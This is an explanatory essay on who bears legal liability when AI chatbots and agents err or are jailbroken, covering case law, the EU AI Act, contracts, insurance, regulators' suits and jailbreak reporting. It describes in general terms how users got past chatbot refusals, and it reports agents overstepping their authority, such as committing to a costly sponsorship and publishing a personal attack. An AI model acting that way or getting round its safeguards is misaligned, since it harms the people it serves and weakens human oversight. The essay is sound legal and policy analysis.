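The best-known decision about a deployer's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The case concerned a wrong answer, not a jailbreak. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

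The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

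*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, supports the idea that a deployer is responsible for its chatbot, but the decision carries limited weight. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal did not consider whether an outside supplier shared the blame.

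The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada also applies poorly to jailbreaks. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own fare policy, but no company can check its assistant against every possible jailbreak. Moffatt won because he reasonably believed the chatbot's answer, and a person who has tricked a chatbot can seldom claim that. In December 2023, a user got a California car dealership's chatbot, built on ChatGPT, to agree to sell him a car for one dollar. He did not get the car, and he would have had trouble persuading a court that he took the offer seriously. The injured woman in the retailer example would not face this problem, because her claim does not depend on having believed the assistant.

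Two incidents that Yao discusses show that the harm an agent can do depends heavily on the powers its deployer gives it, although nobody had jailbroken either agent. In the first, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In the second, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had let it publish without review. Requiring approval before an agent pays or publishes would help prevent both kinds of mistake and limit what an attacker could do by jailbreaking the agent.

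### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for deployers, but only for those that use high-risk systems. A shop's support assistant would not normally be one, while a tool that ranks job applicants would. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to:

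- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
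- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

Ignoring a jailbreak could breach these duties, though the jailbreak itself does not. The duty to stop using a system, like Article 15's rule on third parties, fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking, because a CV with hidden instructions is a danger even when the employer follows the provider's instructions for the tool. A recruiter who jailbreaks the tool is probably not following those instructions, so the employer could argue that this duty does not apply. The employer would still have to explain why its oversight and monitoring missed the recruiter's conduct.

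### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also take on a provider's much heavier duties, including responsibility for the robustness that Article 15 requires. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

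*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment of the tool did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider.

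For example, a company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes a provider because it has given the chatbot a new purpose, even if it has not changed the underlying model. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if its personnel staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs, or if an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

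When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider must help it comply, including by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". These could include known jailbreaks. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a restriction may therefore become responsible for a system's robustness without learning what weaknesses the original provider knows about.

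A company can also be the provider of a low-risk system. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name. A retailer that builds a branded assistant on a rented model may likewise be both provider and deployer of the assistant, while the laboratory remains the provider of the model. For an ordinary support assistant, the provider's main duty is to design it so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Provider status does not bring the assistant under Article 15.

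### How contracts move the loss

Contracts between a developer and a deployer cannot take away an injured stranger's right to sue either of them, but they can determine who finally pays. They do this mainly through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, Anthropic must defend business customers only against claims that their use of the service infringes intellectual property. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to their users' inputs or to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy. A jailbreak prompt is a user's input, so the customer may have to pay for a prompt it did not write. The customer's duty does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. These exceptions do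 not mention ordinary negligence, and the two sides could dispute whether "violations of law" includes it.

The terms also limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, but this cap does not apply to indemnities. Suppose the retailer pays Anthropic $60,000 a year and the injured woman wins $2 million. If she wins it from the retailer, the retailer can recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic under these terms, and only if it has a valid claim. If she wins it from Anthropic, the retailer may have to cover the full $2 million plus legal costs. If the retailer cannot pay, Anthropic bears the loss, so it still has a reason to be careful despite the indemnity.

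The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement went further by requiring customers to cover claims related to their own applications, whether or not anybody had broken the rules. Customers also promised not to "permit" users to bypass safety measures. A customer could argue that it does not permit a jailbreak it tried to prevent, but that argument would be weak if the customer knew about the technique and did nothing. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a later version took effect on January 1, 2026.

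Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses even its intellectual property protection if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features or restrictions. A single user's jailbreak might therefore void the customer's protection for the resulting output. The same terms make users of OpenAI's personal agents responsible for what the agents do, so a user in the position of the man with the Davos sponsorship would probably bear the loss.

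Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets more specific conditions. For open-ended text or code generation on its Azure OpenAI service, the customer must keep Microsoft's jailbreak filter on, test its product for copied material, and produce the test report if it makes a claim. The commitment covers only intellectual property claims, so Microsoft would not have to pay the retailer's damages under it even if the retailer met these conditions. But the conditions reward precautions that a deployer controls, while OpenAI's wording can make the deployer pay for user conduct it could not prevent.

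Open-weight models often come with even less protection for the companies that deploy them. The widely used MIT and Apache 2.0 licences exclude warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability for damage. The retailer that ran such a model without a filter would probably have to bear the whole cost itself.

### Insurance

A deployer's ordinary business insurance may not cover the rest, because insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. If the retailer's policy contained it, the insurer could refuse to pay for the woman's injuries. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies covering directors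 and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI tools. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than initially expected. This suits a chatbot whose accuracy declines, but it may not cover a jailbreak that would have worked just as well on the day the policy began, unless the insurer had measured the chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks at the start.

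Insurers can also ask about testing, filters and access controls before they agree to cover a company. A materially false answer can allow an insurer to cancel the policy or refuse a claim, so a retailer might lose its cover if it wrongly stated that its assistant could access only the user's own orders.

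## Safety claims, internal records and bug reports as evidence

An AI developer that misdescribes its safeguards to the public can face a lawsuit or a government investigation, even if nobody can show that it was careless. Such cases depend on what the company claimed and what it knew. Officials who bring them also cite press reports, in which journalists often judge a whole product by one failure.

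### "No guardrails"

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury. It usually gave a brief warning and then a detailed personal plan. In August, the group's chief executive described the reaction as "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." PBS News reported that ChatGPT had refused some requests until the researchers said the information was for a presentation or a friend. So ChatGPT did have guardrails, but it is still a serious criticism that a child could have got past them.

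In May 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* published a journalist's account of using ChatGPT to simulate planning a mass shooting. ChatGPT recommended a rifle. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the conversation to support a general claim that ChatGPT "is ready to give bespoke advice on weapons and tactics" to anyone with a free account. One conversation does not show how often ChatGPT gives such advice.

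That August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They noted that OpenAI had tested its agent without the classifiers it uses in its products, and quoted a commentator who summarised this with the same phrase, "no guardrails". The phrase fairly described the test, but not ChatGPT. People have thus used "no guardrails" both for safeguards that users got around and for safeguards that the company had switched off itself.

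People can also read too much into good results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in its July 2026 tests, but its leader, Gleave, reported in early August that somebody had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

Pollsters surveying views on AI rarely ask whether people would blame the user or the company for a jailbreak, so it is hard to say how many people share the harsher verdicts. Public opinion matters in court because jurors may have read the same headlines.

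### Misleading claims without carelessness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive anyone. The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so testing the claim afterwards is too late.

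In November 2024, the FTC brought a case about a different kind of safeguard, accusing Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons at school entrances. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The FTC did not have to show that Evolv had built the scanner carelessly, because the case concerned Evolv's advertising. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

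How much a jailbreak proves in a deception case depends on the wording of the developer's claim. If a developer advertises that nobody can jailbreak its chatbot, one jailbreak proves the claim false, even if the developer has the best safeguards in the industry. OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida quotes, is harder to disprove because "helps" is a weak claim. Florida would need evidence that ChatGPT often fails to protect ordinary teenagers.

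A claim about past tests can be true and still mislead. "Our testers found no universal jailbreak" remains true after somebody else finds one, but a company that keeps advertising that claim could give customers the wrong impression. Leaving out a partial success can also mislead. Anthropic's June 12 statement about Fable 5 left out UK AISI's progress, so a regulator would have to ask whether the people who relied on the statement were likely to read the system card too.

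Deception law protects people who choose a product, so it fits some victims of jailbreaks poorly. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may not care whether a criminal could get malware from it. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care a lot, and so might a retailer that plans to connect it to customer records. A stranger injured by someone who used a jailbroken model to do it never relied on the advertising.

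The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no misleading claim, but the test is harder to meet. Brinsa notes that the agency must show that the practice caused or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Speculation about what a jailbroken model might do is not enough, but a significant risk of concrete harm can be.

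### The FTC's investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say more. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, the investigation began in the summer and concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts.

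The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, executives from several of these companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Officials say the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The FTC has not named the products or conduct it is examining, and nothing it has confirmed concerns jailbreaks.

Brinsa cites a *New York Post* report that the agency was drafting civil investigative demands, which, much like subpoenas, can compel companies to hand over documents. A 2023 demand to OpenAI suggests what these might cover. *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a note from the law firm FKKS, describes requests for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, everything it had told people about their risks, and its research into how well consumers understood them. With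 these documents, investigators can compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

The FTC also plans to ask METR for information. METR has seen evidence that Anthropic left out of its public risk report, so METR's files could show a gap between what Anthropic claimed publicly and what it knew privately.

### The Florida and Iowa suits

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. The complaint combines claims of deceptive and unfair practices with negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring people that ChatGPT is safe and undergoes adequate safety testing. To win civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must also prove that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so internal records can matter even in a deception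 case.

None of Florida's main allegations depends on a jailbreak. The state describes people who asked for dangerous help and received it, and alleges that ChatGPT also offered dangerous help they had not requested. The allegation closest to a jailbreak is that children can open an account with a false date of birth, which would bypass an access control but not change how the model responds to their requests.

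Florida also alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide, but the *New York Times* reported that Adam got past some refusals by giving a false reason for his questions. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI can show that it had a safeguard, but Florida can reply that a distressed 16-year-old got past it with one sentence. Those facts would support the claim that the safeguards were weak better than the claim that there were none.

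On October 14, Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that OpenAI gave too few warnings and placed too few restrictions on ChatGPT, especially for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). These allegations concern missing safeguards, not jailbreaks. The suits also cover OpenAI's rogue agents, which no user jailbroke (Campbell, 2026, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*).

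OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and it called for industry-wide policies. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but that average is weak evidence about the few who use it for hours during a crisis. The most serious allegations concern such users.

In June 2026, Miller reported that a group of state attorneys general had also demanded OpenAI's internal records about consumer data and the safety of minors (*US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). These records could help them test OpenAI's public claims.

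### What a company's own records can prove

Florida argues that OpenAI has known for years that its product advises people on dangerous acts. As evidence, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model, when given unsafe input, might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes."

The passage proves only that OpenAI had the general knowledge that every leading developer has. In the same report, OpenAI also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and described training that had made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. A court that read the whole report would find evidence of precautions as well as knowledge.

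Florida alleges that OpenAI brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who told reporters, "We basically failed at the process." If internal emails and test schedules confirm these allegations, they would be strong evidence of carelessness. Florida would still have to show that longer testing would probably have revealed the weakness that hurt somebody.

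A red-team result can be even stronger evidence, because it identifies a technique, a date and the version tested. Suppose a developer's testers find that a particular role-play gets the model to give instructions for making explosives, and the developer releases the model without fixing the fault or recording why it accepted the risk. If an attacker later uses the same role-play, the test report proves that the developer knew of the fault. The report proves much less if the attacker uses an unrelated technique.

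A company may also have a record that nobody has read. Brinsa describes tests in which three Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations because somebody had misconfigured the test machines. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its transcripts. Although the transcripts do not prove that anyone at Anthropic knew in April, an investigator could use them to ask whether a reasonable company would have looked sooner. The same question would arise if logs contained months of successful jailbreaks that no one had reviewed.

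In American federal courts, a victim generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. A developer can therefore block a jailbreak after an attack without giving the victim new proof of fault. The rule does not cover tests and warnings from before the injury, so it does not protect a company that looked for problems from having its findings used against it.

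### The worry that records deter testing

A company may prefer not to create records that could help victims sue it. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024, and Florida's use of the GPT-4 report shows that it is realistic.

An example with invented numbers shows how liability can discourage testing. Suppose a developer that doesn't test its safeguards faces a 2% yearly chance of an attack that leads to a $100 million claim. With few documents to rely on, the victim would win 30% of the time, so the developer's expected loss is $600,000 a year. Testing the safeguards and fixing what it can would cut the chance of an attack by 40%, to 1.2%. But the tests would also leave a record of weaknesses the developer couldn't fix, which would raise the victim's chance of winning to 60%. The developer's expected loss would then rise to $720,000 a year, plus the cost of the tests.

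The result changes if courts treat a failure to test as carelessness. If the victim would win 60% of the time against a developer that ran no tests, that developer's expected loss would be $1.2 million. Testing would then save it $480,000, minus the cost of the tests. Even then, a company might test without writing down candid conclusions, or send the results through its lawyers to try to keep them confidential.

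### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Outsiders' reports can create records that a company cannot avoid, but only if there is somewhere to send them. Gleave wrote an August 2026 essay on this problem with Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

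Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. It relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. They also dispute Google's argument, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

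Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may not know whether the agreement allows them to warn that company.

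These agreements have a purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help a terrorist. But they last much longer than that purpose requires. They also keep evidence from the people who might use it. A court could order the developer to produce the report, but a victim who has never heard of it may not know to ask.

Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the model's suspension. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that this programme is more open than the one for weapons because of outside pressure more than the severity of the risk.

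Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, which makes it easier to dismiss a finding. Anthropic's severity scale would help only with cyber jailbreaks.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for reporting problems with its models. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

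If somebody later hurt people with the same jailbreak, that email would be powerful evidence because it was specific, dated, and sent where xAI had asked people to send such reports. The automated reply would make it hard for xAI to deny receiving it. xAI's lack of any further reply does not prove that it left the weakness in place, since engineers may have fixed it without answering, and it does not prove a motive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may lead companies to ignore reports, but a small or disorganised safety team could also fail to answer them.

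### Four remedies

Texas has tried to protect companies that look for problems. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI systems with certain harmful aims, such as encouraging suicide or crime. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. It also has a defence if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, which would cover many jailbreaks.

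The Texas defence removes one reason not to test, but probably a minor one. The Act is aimed at intentional conduct, so a company that merely failed to stop a jailbreak would rarely have violated it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the defence does not apply when an injured person sues for negligence. The company's test results could still be evidence in that lawsuit. To remove that risk, a law would have to keep the results out of court, as a federal law does for some hospital safety reports, but some victims would then be unable to prove good claims.

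Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have gone much further by limiting developers' liability for mass harm. As introduced, it would have protected a developer that had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill in April, then withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

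Supporters of such a limit can argue that a company with less to fear from lawsuits will test more openly. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that never looked for jailbreaks would be hard to call reckless, while one that found a dangerous jailbreak and released the model anyway could lose its protection. Negligence also covers what a company should have known, so the bill could have rewarded ignorance more than ordinary negligence law does. The duty to publish safety reports would offset this only if the reports had to include serious tests.

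Legal protection for good-faith researchers would encourage outsiders to look for jailbreaks, even if the developer objects. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy less clearly covers someone who coaxes a chatbot into describing a weapon, and it does not stop a developer from banning the researcher's account or suing over its terms of use. A stronger protection could cover anyone who reports a jailbreak promptly, extracts no more harmful material than necessary and keeps it private while the developer works on a fix. These conditions would make it difficult for a criminal to pose as a researcher after getting caught. More outside reports would also put more warnings in developers' files, so developers would gain less by avoiding their own tests.

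Companies may not answer a report even when the law protects the person who sent it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearing house that would receive jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Researchers would stay silent for a limited period while the companies worked on a fix, and could then publish and collect a reward. The clearing house would also publish how long each company took.

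Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

A clearing house changes the developer's incentive more directly than the other remedies do. An independent body would hold a dated copy of each report, so a developer could no longer keep a report out of a future lawsuit by ignoring it. A developer that expects others to find and record its weaknesses is better off finding them first.

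It is harder to decide when publishing a jailbreak is safe than when publishing a software flaw is, because a software company can often close a flaw completely, while a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave close variants working. A store of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI cannot make a developer act on the reports it delivers.
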